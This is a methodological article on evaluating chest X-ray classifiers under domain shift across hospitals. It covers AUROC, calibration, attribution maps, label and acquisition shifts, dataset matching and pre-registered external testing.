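# Testing chest X-ray classifiers on data from another hospital: discrimination, calibration and attribution under domain shift

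## Three properties of a classifier that can change separately

A chest X-ray classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that estimates which abnormalities a chest radiograph shows. These abnormalities are called findings, and they include fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Developers train the network on past radiographs with a label for each finding. In the large public datasets, most labels come from software that searches the radiologists' written reports, and each dataset comes from a single institution. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes the four datasets that most recent research uses: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (377,110 radiographs), CheXpert from Stanford (224,316), PadChest from Spain (160,868)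 and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) clinical centre (112,120).

A hospital that buys a classifier usually gets one trained on images from other hospitals. Researchers imitate this with an external test, in which they train a model on one dataset, the source, and run it on another, the target, without retraining or retuning it. Three properties can change between the source and the target: how well the model ranks patients, how closely its probabilities match the true frequencies, and which parts of the image its scores depend on. A good result on one gives little assurance about the other two.

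Papers often call such a test "zero-shot", meaning only that the model has not been trained on the target. In the better-known sense of the term, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text scores an image against a written prompt such as "pneumonia" without having had labels for that finding. *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding* (2026) uses the term this way. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) includes a "zero-shot" CheXpert score for a model called CXR-CLIP, but warns that some public versions of the model had CheXpert in their training data. For those versions, the test would be zero-shot in the prompting sense but not external. The external tests described below do not use text prompts.

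### From the image to a flag

For each finding the network produces one raw score, a number known as a logit, which can take any value. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, for example, gave two standard networks a final layer with two outputs, one logit for pneumothorax and one for pleural effusion. A patient can have both, so the network treats them as separate yes-or-no questions and the two probabilities need not add up to 1. The sigmoid function turns a logit z into a probability p:

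p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 to about 0.90, and a logit of −2.2 to about 0.10. The function is always increasing, so the patient with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

The model then flags a finding as present if its probability exceeds a decision threshold. The threshold need not be 0.5, and it can differ between hospitals. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, give the hypothetical case of a model whose best threshold is 0.5 on the NIH images and 0.8 on PadChest. With those thresholds, the model would flag a finding with a probability of 0.79 on an NIH image but not on a PadChest image.

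### Ranking, probability and evidence

Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients with a finding above patients without it. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that patients without the finding tend to score higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would not change it.

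Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients given a probability of 0.7, about 70% should have the finding. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across groups of similar predictions. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated classifier would ruin its calibration.

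Attribution concerns the evidence behind a model's score. An attribution map is a heatmap that assigns parts of the image a share of that score. For pneumonia, most of that share would ideally fall inside the lungs, and a map that highlights the corner of the film is a reason for suspicion. Several methods produce such maps, and how far to trust them is a separate question.

Discrimination and calibration can change separately. Suppose a model gives four patients pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first two are ill. The ill patient scores higher in all four pairings of an ill patient with a healthy one, so AUROC is 1. But the mean prediction is 0.75, while the observed frequency is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 flags all four patients. Subtracting 1.2 from each logit changes the probabilities to roughly 0.73, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.31, which lowers their mean to 0.5 without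 changing the ranking. Conversely, a model that gives all four patients 0.5 matches the observed frequency exactly but ranks them no better than chance.

Neither number depends on which part of the image the model used to produce the scores. Suppose the two ill patients were X-rayed on a ward where technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the image, and the two healthy ones in a clinic that uses a fainter marker. A model that responds to the marker and ignores the lungs could produce the same four scores, and therefore the same AUROC and mean. Shifting its logits by 1.2 would correct its average prediction too. But the model would fail at a hospital where the type of marker is unrelated to illness.

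### Prevalence, acquisition and annotation

Whether a property survives the move depends partly on what differs between the two datasets. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, supply the vocabulary. They write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. They distinguish five kinds of shift, of which three matter most here. (The other two concern differences in the population's anatomy and in how a disease shows itself in the body.)

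In a prevalence shift, the finding becomes rarer or more common, but positive and negative cases look the same as before, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Real hospitals seldom provide a pure case, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) creates one by resampling chest X-ray test sets to contain more or less pneumonia. AUROC should stay the same, apart from sampling noise, because it compares ill patients with healthy ones and neither group has changed. Calibration should worsen, because a film that looks equally typical of both groups ought to get a probability equal to the prevalence. If the prevalence is 0.30 at one hospital and 0.03 at another, a model that has learned the first figure will still output 0.30 for that film at the second. (Roschewitz and colleagues' formal definition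 holds P(Y|X) fixed instead, which would leave calibration intact. Castro and colleagues' definition fits the resampling better.) *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that accuracy also changes with prevalence, as does the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of ill patients flagged.

An acquisition shift changes how images are made, P(X|Z), so the same chest yields a different image. *RadEdit* (2023) lists the usual consequences as differences in resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an example within one hospital system. At Mount Sinai in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and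 the archive stored the emergency films in an inverted colour scheme, with air in white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Acquisition shift can damage any of the three properties, and we can't predict which from its definition.

Annotation shift is a change in P(Y|X), the way labels are assigned to a given image. The software of Zech and colleagues labelled a Mount Sinai film positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH labels. Cohen and colleagues compared the original NIH labels with later relabellings of the same images and found F1 agreement as low as 10% for pneumonia. Such a shift can change measured AUROC and calibration even though the model's score for each image stays the same. The usual attribution methods need only the image and the model, so relabelling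 cannot alter the map for a given image, but it can alter an average of maps over "positive" cases by changing which images are included.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to moving these models between hospitals is a shift in the labels, and that differences in the images matter less. More than half of the findings transferred well while the rest gave very variable results, which they would not expect if only the images differed. The argument is fair but not conclusive, since a change of scanner could blur small nodules and still leave an enlarged heart easy to see.

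In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. Pneumonia labels were positive for 34.2% of Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They attribute the gap partly to sicker patients, most of them inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly to the looser labelling. The label counts alone don't show how much each contributed. Castro and colleagues note a related difficulty with any label taken from a radiology report. The radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image, so the label may reflect information that isn't in the image.

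### The early external tests

Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks of this kind work on radiographs from other hospitals. They collected 158,323 radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana University, trained the same type of network on different combinations, and measured how well each detected pneumonia. The model trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on NIH images, 0.695 on Mount Sinai's and 0.725 on Indiana's. The Mount Sinai model had an AUROC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai images, 0.717 on the NIH's and 0.756 on Indiana's. A model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined and 0.815 on Indiana's. Three of these five drops were statistically significant. The other two were at Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could easily have missed a real drop there.

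The model's AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images taken separately. Most pneumonia cases in the pooled set came from Mount Sinai and most of the other films came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank most pairs of films with and without pneumonia correctly. A rule that ignored the images and scored each patient by hospital prevalence reached 0.861. To test whether networks exploit this, the researchers built training cohorts that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. With equal prevalence, AUROC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% prevalence at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled data and fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

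A separate network also identified the hospital of origin for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, although most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. Because these heatmaps come from the hospital-identification network, they cannot show which features the pneumonia models used. The experiment with engineered prevalence provides the evidence on that question.

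Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can We Trust Deep Learning Models Diagnosis?*, ran the exchange across three of the public datasets, with AUROC as the only measure. Averaged over eight labels, the results were:

| Trained on | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.832 | 0.594 | 0.649 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 |

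On every test set, the model trained on data from the same source does best. The CheXpert model loses about two points or less on outside data, while the ChestX-ray14 model loses around twenty. Part of the larger loss comes from the label "No Finding", on which the ChestX-ray14 model scored 0.268 on CheXpert, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Poorer images would push the score towards 0.5, so a reversed ranking looks more like a mismatch in what the label means or in how the study mapped it. Pooch and colleagues also name label extraction as a possible cause.

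Later reviews also found that performance tended to fall on external data across radiology, though usually by less. In the 77 studies where the systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare internal and external performance, the average fall was 6%, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Yu, Mohajer and Eng examined 86 algorithms and found that over 80% did worse on external data. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, 24% did substantially worse. Performance can also improve on external data. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a childhood pneumonia model's AUROC was 5 to 11% higher on the external images. The researchers attributed the gain to the labels, because human readers had agreed with one another on more of those images.

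This early work focused on discrimination. Zech and colleagues published calibration plots with poor slopes, ranging from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 would mean that observed frequencies rise in step with predictions. But they put the plots in the supporting material and based their main comparisons on AUROC. Cohen and colleagues deliberately removed calibration as a factor by rescaling each model's outputs on the test data so that 0.5 was always the best threshold.

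More recent studies also examine calibration and attribution. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) studies attribution maps, which it calls saliency maps. Zhang and colleagues measured AUROC and ECE and inspected heatmaps for models trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. One network's AUROC fell by 7.8 points for pneumothorax and 7.7 for pleural effusion, but its ECE on MIMIC-CXR was 0.022 for pneumothorax and 0.181 for effusion. The AUROC drops are rough estimates because the CheXpert figures come from only 202 images, and a rare finding such as pneumothorax tends to have a small ECE because most of its predictions are correctly close to zero. Even so, the eightfold difference in ECE could not have been predicted from the AUROC drops.

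## Choosing the external dataset and fixing the test in advance

In Zhang and colleagues' test, AUROC for pneumothorax fell by 7.8 points, but the labelling method changed along with the hospital. The source score came from CheXpert validation images that three radiologists had labelled by looking at the films, while the target score used MIMIC-CXR labels that software had extracted from written reports. The researchers had also used the validation images to choose the best version of each network, which tends to inflate the source score. The drop therefore combines the effects of changing hospital and labelling method with some selection bias, and these cannot be separated using the published numbers.

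Researchers can avoid most of this by settling the design before they see any result on the target. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the source and the target.
2. Split the data by patient.
3. Match the label definitions.
4. Match the image processing.
5. Freeze the weights, the decision thresholds and any calibration.
6. Write down the hypotheses.
7. Run the model on the target once.

### Choosing a source and a target

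The right target dataset depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a model will work on emergency patients needs a dataset that includes many of them. Testing on a dataset that closely resembles the source data gives little assurance that the model will work elsewhere.

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the first release of the NIH images. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Stanford images, including 700 studies that radiologists labelled directly from the images. For *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), Johnson, Pollard and colleagues ran the Stanford labelling software and a second program on reports from Boston. *PadChest* (2019) covers a hospital in Alicante, and *VinDr-CXR* (2020) covers two in Hanoi. Shenzhen and Montgomery are small tuberculosis collections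 from China and the United States. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library that loads chest X-ray datasets and models in a common format, treats these two collections as a single set.

| Dataset | Hospital | Size | Views | Label source | Use as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Frontal | Software, from reports | Many cases of most findings, but noisy labels |
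| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Frontal and lateral | Software, from reports; radiologists for 700 studies | The radiologist-labelled part, for common findings |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, US | 377,110 images, 227,827 studies | Two-thirds frontal, the rest nearly all lateral | Software, from reports | Emergency patients; same 14 labels as CheXpert |
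| PadChest | San Juan hospital, Alicante, Spain | 168,861 images, 109,931 studies | Frontal and lateral | Partly by hand, the rest by software | A European hospital; many rarer findings |
| VinDr-CXR | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital, Vietnam | 18,000 images | Frontal, PA only | Radiologists, from images | Cleaner labels, with findings located on the image |
| Shenzhen and Montgomery | China and US | 800 images together | Frontal | Tuberculosis label only | Tuberculosis models only |

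In a PA (posteroanterior) view, the beam enters through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. In an AP (anteroposterior) view, it enters through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Published image counts for PadChest vary. The dataset's own paper gives 168,861, Rafferty and Rajan give 160,868, and *TorchXRayVision* lists 158,626, so a study should state how many files it used.

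Datasets with different names can contain the same films. *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a literature review, notes that the images in the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax dataset came from the NIH collection. A model trained on the NIH images may already have learned from some of the SIIM-ACR cases, which would then not be external. Ready-made models carry the same risk. The *TorchXRayVision* models marked "all" were trained on as many datasets as the developers had available, which leaves few public sets for an external test.

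A dataset's official test split may also differ from the hospital's usual patients. Johnson and colleagues chose the MIMIC-CXR test set to cover every finding, and 89.1% of its studies have at least one, compared with 76.5% of the training studies. Such changes in prevalence affect calibration more than AUROC. Zhang and colleagues used this split.

### Splitting by patient

The NIH dataset has about 3.6 films per patient. If some of a patient's films go into training and others into the test set, the network can score well by recognising the patient. That inflates the source score and exaggerates the drop at the external hospital.

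*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* held out 20% of the NIH patients (6,161 people, 21,834 films) as a test set. Rare findings can make random splits uneven, so the researchers generated 50 splits and kept the one with the most similar prevalences in the training and test sets. They then set aside 15% of the training patients as a validation set and used it, rather than the test set, to choose the network version and the thresholds.

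Patient identifiers also matter in the target dataset, because repeated films of one person are not independent, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. VinDr-CXR has no patient identifiers, so the saliency study had to count each film as a separate patient. If a dataset has them, *TorchXRayVision* can restrict it to one image per patient.

### Matching the findings

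The saliency study trained its models on the 14 NIH findings and tested them on CheXpert's radiologist-labelled films and the VinDr-CXR test set. The researchers dropped hernia, which had no counterpart at either target. The NIH labels separate masses from nodules, whereas CheXpert has "lung lesion" and VinDr-CXR has "nodule/mass", so they merged the two NIH labels into "lesion". That left twelve findings, with these numbers of positive films:

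| Finding | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 2,251 | 233 | 86 |
| Cardiomegaly | 540 | 220 | 309 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 847 | 61 | 96 |
| Edema | 484 | 121 | 0 |
| Effusion | 2,618 | 169 | 111 |
| Emphysema | 502 | not labelled | 3 |
| Fibrosis | 332 | not labelled | 217 |
| Infiltration | 3,893 | not labelled | 58 |
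| Lesion | 2,197 | 10 | 176 |
| Pleural thickening | 692 | not labelled | 169 |
| Pneumonia | 276 | 19 | 246 |
| Pneumothorax | 940 | 16 | 18 |

CheXpert has labels for eight of the twelve findings. For VinDr-CXR, the researchers required at least ten positive films for each finding, which excluded edema and emphysema and left ten findings. That minimum is low, because with only ten positive films, AUROC falls by 0.10 if one of them drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

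A merged finding also needs a scoring rule. The study measured how far the mass and nodule scores each lay above their thresholds and used the larger margin, so the model flags a lesion whenever it would flag either one. This margin works for ranking and flagging, but it isn't a probability. If the model gives a mass a probability of 0.3 and a nodule 0.2, the probability of at least one could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how often they occur together. A calibration test should either use a separate rule for merged findings, fixed in advance, or leave them out.

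Without this matching, a study may score a model on a finding it was not trained to predict. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, got uninformative predictions for lung opacity from three models whose training labels did not include it. Such a poor score is not caused by the change of hospital. *TorchXRayVision* helps prevent a related mistake by marking a label as missing, not negative, when a dataset doesn't cover the finding.

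Labels with the same name can have different definitions. Wang and colleagues called a report normal if their software found no disease in it, or if it found a term such as "normal size". The CheXpert software assigns "No Finding" when no pathology on its own list is positive or uncertain. Pooch and colleagues found the reversed ranking for "No Finding" between these two datasets, though that doesn't prove the definitions caused it.

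### Recomputing the source score

Dropping findings also changes the source score. On the same NIH films, the saliency study's DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, had a mean AUROC of 0.847 over all 14 NIH findings, 0.857 over the eight shared with CheXpert, and 0.829 over the ten usable at VinDr-CXR.

On CheXpert, the network's mean AUROC was 0.824, which is 3.3 points below its NIH mean for the same findings but only 2.3 points below its NIH mean for all 14 findings. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.893, which is 6.4 points above the NIH mean for the same findings but only 4.6 points above the 14-finding mean. Using the 14-finding mean understates the change in both cases, but it could overstate the change in others. If the shared findings are the hard ones, a model can appear to get worse even when its performance on them hasn't changed.

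The same reasoning applies to views, since VinDr-CXR contains only PA films, while 38.4% of the NIH test films are AP. The NIH averages cover both, so part of the rise may come from leaving out films of sicker patients, which are often harder to read. Recomputing the NIH averages on PA films alone would test this.

### Uncertain and blank labels

The CheXpert software gives each finding one of four labels: positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the report doesn't mention it. Irvin and colleagues trained networks with five policies for the uncertain labels and measured AUROC on 200 studies that radiologists had labelled:

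| Treatment of uncertain labels in training | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Count as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Count as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Replace with an earlier model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
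| Treat as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

The best and worst policies differed by a statistically significant amount only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly, although a test on 200 studies could easily miss a moderate difference. The wording of the reports partly explains why counting uncertain labels as positive works better for atelectasis than for consolidation. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the software labels as uncertain for both, but the radiologists who read the films often decided on atelectasis alone.

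Irvin and colleagues' final model handled uncertain training labels differently for different findings. Zhang and colleagues counted them all as positive and said the original study recommended this, which overstates its recommendation. For effusion, one of Zhang and colleagues' two findings, the original study had chosen to treat uncertain labels as a third class, though the AUROC difference was tiny.

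The choice can matter far more for calibration. In CheXpert's training data, pneumonia is positive in 2.4% of studies and uncertain in 8.3%. Counting uncertain cases as positive raises the training prevalence to 10.8%. If those cases are counted as negative in the target dataset, the network's predictions could be more than four times too high on average, even if the patients and images are the same.

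Many studies leave uncertain cases out of the test. Zhang and colleagues did so with MIMIC-CXR, reducing the films for effusion from 1,835 to 1,702. Leaving these cases out probably makes the test easier than practice, where the model also has to score doubtful films. For CheXpert's validation and test sets, Irvin and colleagues kept the hard films in by asking radiologists to mark doubtful findings as likely or unlikely, then counting them as positive or negative accordingly. Testers can't make this choice with the NIH data, because Wang and colleagues' software discarded uncertain mentions, leaving those films without a positive label for the finding.

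Blank labels can distort prevalence even more, because radiologists mention some findings mainly when they are present. In Johnson and colleagues' main label count, atelectasis is positive in 45,088 studies and explicitly negative in only 937. Leaving out the blanks gives a prevalence of 98%, while counting them as negative gives about 20%. For pneumothorax, whose absence radiologists often state, the figures are 18% and 4%. Counting blanks as negative is usually the better choice, but it gives a false negative label to any abnormality the radiologist didn't mention.

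The labelling software can do worse at a new hospital. On Stanford reports, its F1 score for detecting uncertain mentions was 0.94 for atelectasis and 0.82 for pneumonia. On the Boston reports that Johnson and colleagues checked by hand, the scores were 0.40 and 0.47. The Boston scores are rough because the sample had only 17 uncertain mentions of atelectasis and 62 of pneumonia. Still, a study that uses the same software at both hospitals should not assume that it makes the same errors at each.

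### Labels from images and labels from reports

Fytas and colleagues tested how much it matters whether labels come from the image or the report by creating both for the same patients. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 frontal films from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the films. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. The researchers repeated this on 735 MIMIC-CXR films, without the senior reader, and scored a range of classifiers and vision-language models against each set of labels.

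In the Cambridge data, 75% of the films with atelectasis on the image labels were not positive on the report labels. For consolidation, 63% of the films positive on the report labels were not positive on the image labels. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the image and report labels was about 0.55 for effusion but only 0.22 for consolidation, although the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly (0.94) on what the reports said about consolidation. A likely reason is that a report can draw on more than the image, as Castro and colleagues noted. For example, the patient's history helps a radiologist decide whether a white patch is consolidation or something else.

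The models' mean AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. The model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels, but rankings for effusion barely changed.

Labels can differ depending on which section of a report they come from. On MIMIC-CXR, labels from the "Findings" section, which describes the film, and the "Impression" section, which summarises the conclusions, had an average kappa of only 0.31. CheXpert's labels come from the Impression alone. MIMIC-CXR's come from the Impression in 83% of reports and from other text in the rest, and the NIH software used both sections. Researchers who move between these datasets can therefore change the reference standard without meaning to.

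Image labels are better for testing whether a model detects what is visible on the film, and report labels are better for testing whether it agrees with the clinical interpretation. Fytas and colleagues don't claim that either kind of label is the truth. Image labels can be unreliable too, since the two radiologists' kappa for atelectasis on the Cambridge films was only 0.15. All the annotators also came from one institution, and another group might label the same films differently.

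Random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a fraction a of the films labelled positive are really negative, and a fraction b of those labelled negative are really positive. If the errors fall at random within each true group, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a true AUROC of 0.90, a = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the measured AUROC is about 0.81. When Wang and colleagues checked their software against human annotations of reports from Indiana, about a third of its pneumonia labels were wrong. That error rate alone would reduce the measured AUROC to about 0.76 if the true value were 0.90. However, the check included only 40 pneumonia cases, and real errors probably cluster on doubtful films.

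Cleaner labels therefore plausibly produced much of the rise from NIH to VinDr-CXR, as the saliency study suggests. Zhang and colleagues went from radiologists' labels to report labels, so noisier labels may have enlarged the drop they found. Neither change in AUROC measures the effect of the new hospital alone.

### Matching the images

Public datasets also differ in how their creators converted the radiographs from DICOM, the hospital file format that stores pixel values together with instructions for displaying them. Wang and colleagues applied the default display settings and shrank the NIH images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Johnson and colleagues applied histogram equalisation to the MIMIC-CXR images, which spreads the pixel values so that each grey level occurs about equally often. Testing a model trained on the NIH files on the MIMIC-CXR files therefore introduces a change in contrast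 caused by the conversion. Researchers can avoid this by starting from MIMIC-CXR's original DICOM files.

VinDr-CXR comes as DICOM files, so users have to do the conversion themselves. The saliency study applied the stored display settings, inverted images stored with black and white reversed, and stretched each image to the full range of grey levels. *TorchXRayVision* avoids that last step and scales by the range the file format allows, because stretching can add contrast absent from the original. Either method can work if the source and target images are converted the same way. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the effect of inconsistent conversion for a failure to generalise.

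The views need to match as well. The NIH dataset has no lateral films, so a model trained on it hasn't learned to score them. Testing that model on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR without removing the lateral films will show a drop in performance that wouldn't occur at a hospital using frontal films.

### Freezing the model and opening the target once

Before running the model on the target data, researchers should fix its weights, its threshold for each finding and any calibration. The saliency study chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on the NIH validation set, taking the median over 25 random resamples of that set to make them more stable. Zhang and colleagues fitted their temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number, on CheXpert and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR. Tuning thresholds on the target data instead tests how well the model could do after local adjustment.

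Ready-made models may adjust their outputs in ways the user doesn't see. *TorchXRayVision* applies Cohen and colleagues' rescaling, which is fitted on held-out data from the source so that the best threshold there becomes 0.5. If the best threshold was 0.2, a raw output of 0.2 becomes 0.5 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.75. A calibration test that treats the rescaled numbers as the network's original probabilities will partly measure the rescaling.

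The hypotheses should also be set before the results are known. Testing a single model on eight findings in CheXpert and ten in VinDr-CXR produces 18 AUROC comparisons. If performance had not changed, and the comparisons were independent with a 5% false-positive rate each, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be about 60%. The saliency study specified three hypotheses and a primary outcome before the analysis and labelled its later additions as exploratory. A good plan also states the minimum number of positives, the policy for uncertain labels and the size of drop that would matter in practice. Registering the plan publicly, with a date, lets readers check that it preceded the results.

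The final step is to run the frozen model on the target and keep the result. A team that sees a poor AUROC, changes the contrast settings and tries again has started tuning on the target, even if the weights stay fixed. Researchers can catch many genuine mistakes, such as the inverted emergency films at Mount Sinai, by looking at target images before computing any scores. VinDr-CXR makes this easy because it has 15,000 training images separate from its 3,000 test images. If the team finds a mistake only after the run, it should publish the results from before and after the correction, and ideally test the corrected version on another dataset it hasn't opened.

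## Measuring ranking and testing the decision threshold

After the frozen model scores the target films, researchers can measure how well it ranks those patients and how well its source threshold works on them. They need both measurements because a model can have the same AUROC at a new hospital and still miss most of the patients it would have detected at the old one.

### What AUROC cannot detect

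AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves that order leaves it unchanged. Examples are adding the same constant to every logit and dividing every logit by the same positive number. A pure prevalence shift also leaves AUROC unchanged.

Suppose the logits of positive and negative films are normally distributed with means 1 and −1, respectively, and both distributions have standard deviation 1. The difference between a random positive logit and a random negative one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the developer wants the model to flag 95% of positive films (95% sensitivity), the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below the positive mean, at −0.645. Specificity, the share of negative films the model leaves unflagged, is then Φ(0.355), or about 64%.

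Now suppose the scanner at the new hospital lowers every logit by 2. The means become −1 and −3, and AUROC is still 0.92. With the threshold still at −0.645, sensitivity falls to about 36% and specificity rises to about 99%. The model now misses about 64 of every 100 ill patients, up from 5. Lowering the threshold to −2.645 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity.

The table adds some other changes to the same model. The finding has a prevalence of 10% except in the last row.

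| Change at the new hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 95% | 64% | 23% |
| Every logit falls by 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 99% | 81% |
| Every logit rises by 2 | 0.92 | over 99% | 5% | 10% |
| The logits of a random half of the films fall by 2 | 0.84 | 66% | 81% | 28% |
| Prevalence falls to 1% | 0.92 | 95% | 64% | 3% |

When every logit falls, the share of flags that are correct rises from 23% to 81%. A radiologist who looked only at the flagged films would conclude that the model had improved.

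AUROC falls when only half the films come from the new scanner, because a positive film from that scanner can score below a negative film from the old one. If ill patients are more likely to get a particular scanner, AUROC can also rise for reasons unrelated to the lungs. For a similar reason, Zech and colleagues' pooled AUROC was higher than the AUROC at either hospital. Studies with several target hospitals should therefore compute AUROC within each hospital before averaging.

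### Reporting AUROC for each finding

An average over findings can stay level while one finding gets much better and another much worse, so a report should give AUROC for each finding, with the number of positive films and a confidence interval. The usual interval comes from a bootstrap over patients:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original.
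2. Include all the films of each patient drawn, twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Recompute AUROC for each finding.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole patients accounts for the dependence between films of the same person. To calculate a confidence interval for the drop in performance from source to target, researchers can resample the two datasets separately and subtract the target result from the source result each time. When comparing two models on the same target data, they should use the same resampled patients for both.

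*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* used 1,000 resamples of this kind. For its DenseNet-121, the interval around the mean AUROC was 0.881 to 0.905 on VinDr-CXR's 3,000 films and 0.794 to 0.853 on CheXpert's 720. The network's mean AUROC for the CheXpert findings was 0.857 on the NIH films, just above the top of the CheXpert interval. This is moderate evidence of a drop on CheXpert, but the size of the drop is quite uncertain.

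For a single finding, the width of the interval depends mostly on the number of positive films. In the example above, a test with 10 positives (the saliency study's minimum) and thousands of negatives would give a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 1.00. With 100 positives, the interval would be about 0.90 to 0.95. Sensitivity is even coarser. CheXpert has 16 positive films for pneumothorax, so each one the model misses lowers sensitivity by about 6 percentage points.

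When AUROC is close to 1, a small drop can also hide a large relative increase in ranking errors, because 1 − AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, tested a Thai company's own classifier on 5,992 films from 13 hospitals. Its mean AUROC over nine findings was 0.994 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.970 at the 13 others. The share of misordered pairs therefore rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.0%, although the researchers call this robust transfer.

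### Sensitivity and specificity at a useful threshold

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published models on 466,135 radiographs from 12 datasets in six countries. For the nine models that output continuous scores, it reported specificity at 95% sensitivity, a threshold a hospital might use to rule out disease. The best two models averaged 0.37, so they would clear only about a third of the healthy films. Roughly four in five of their flags would be wrong. Across all nine models, mean specificity was 0.34 for diffuse findings and 0.15 for focal ones, such as nodules, which occupy a small part of the image.

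Xu and colleagues set the threshold separately on each dataset, using that dataset's own labels, so their 0.37 is a best case for a hospital that has already found the right threshold. It doesn't measure how the model performs when a new hospital keeps the original threshold, which they list as a question for future studies.

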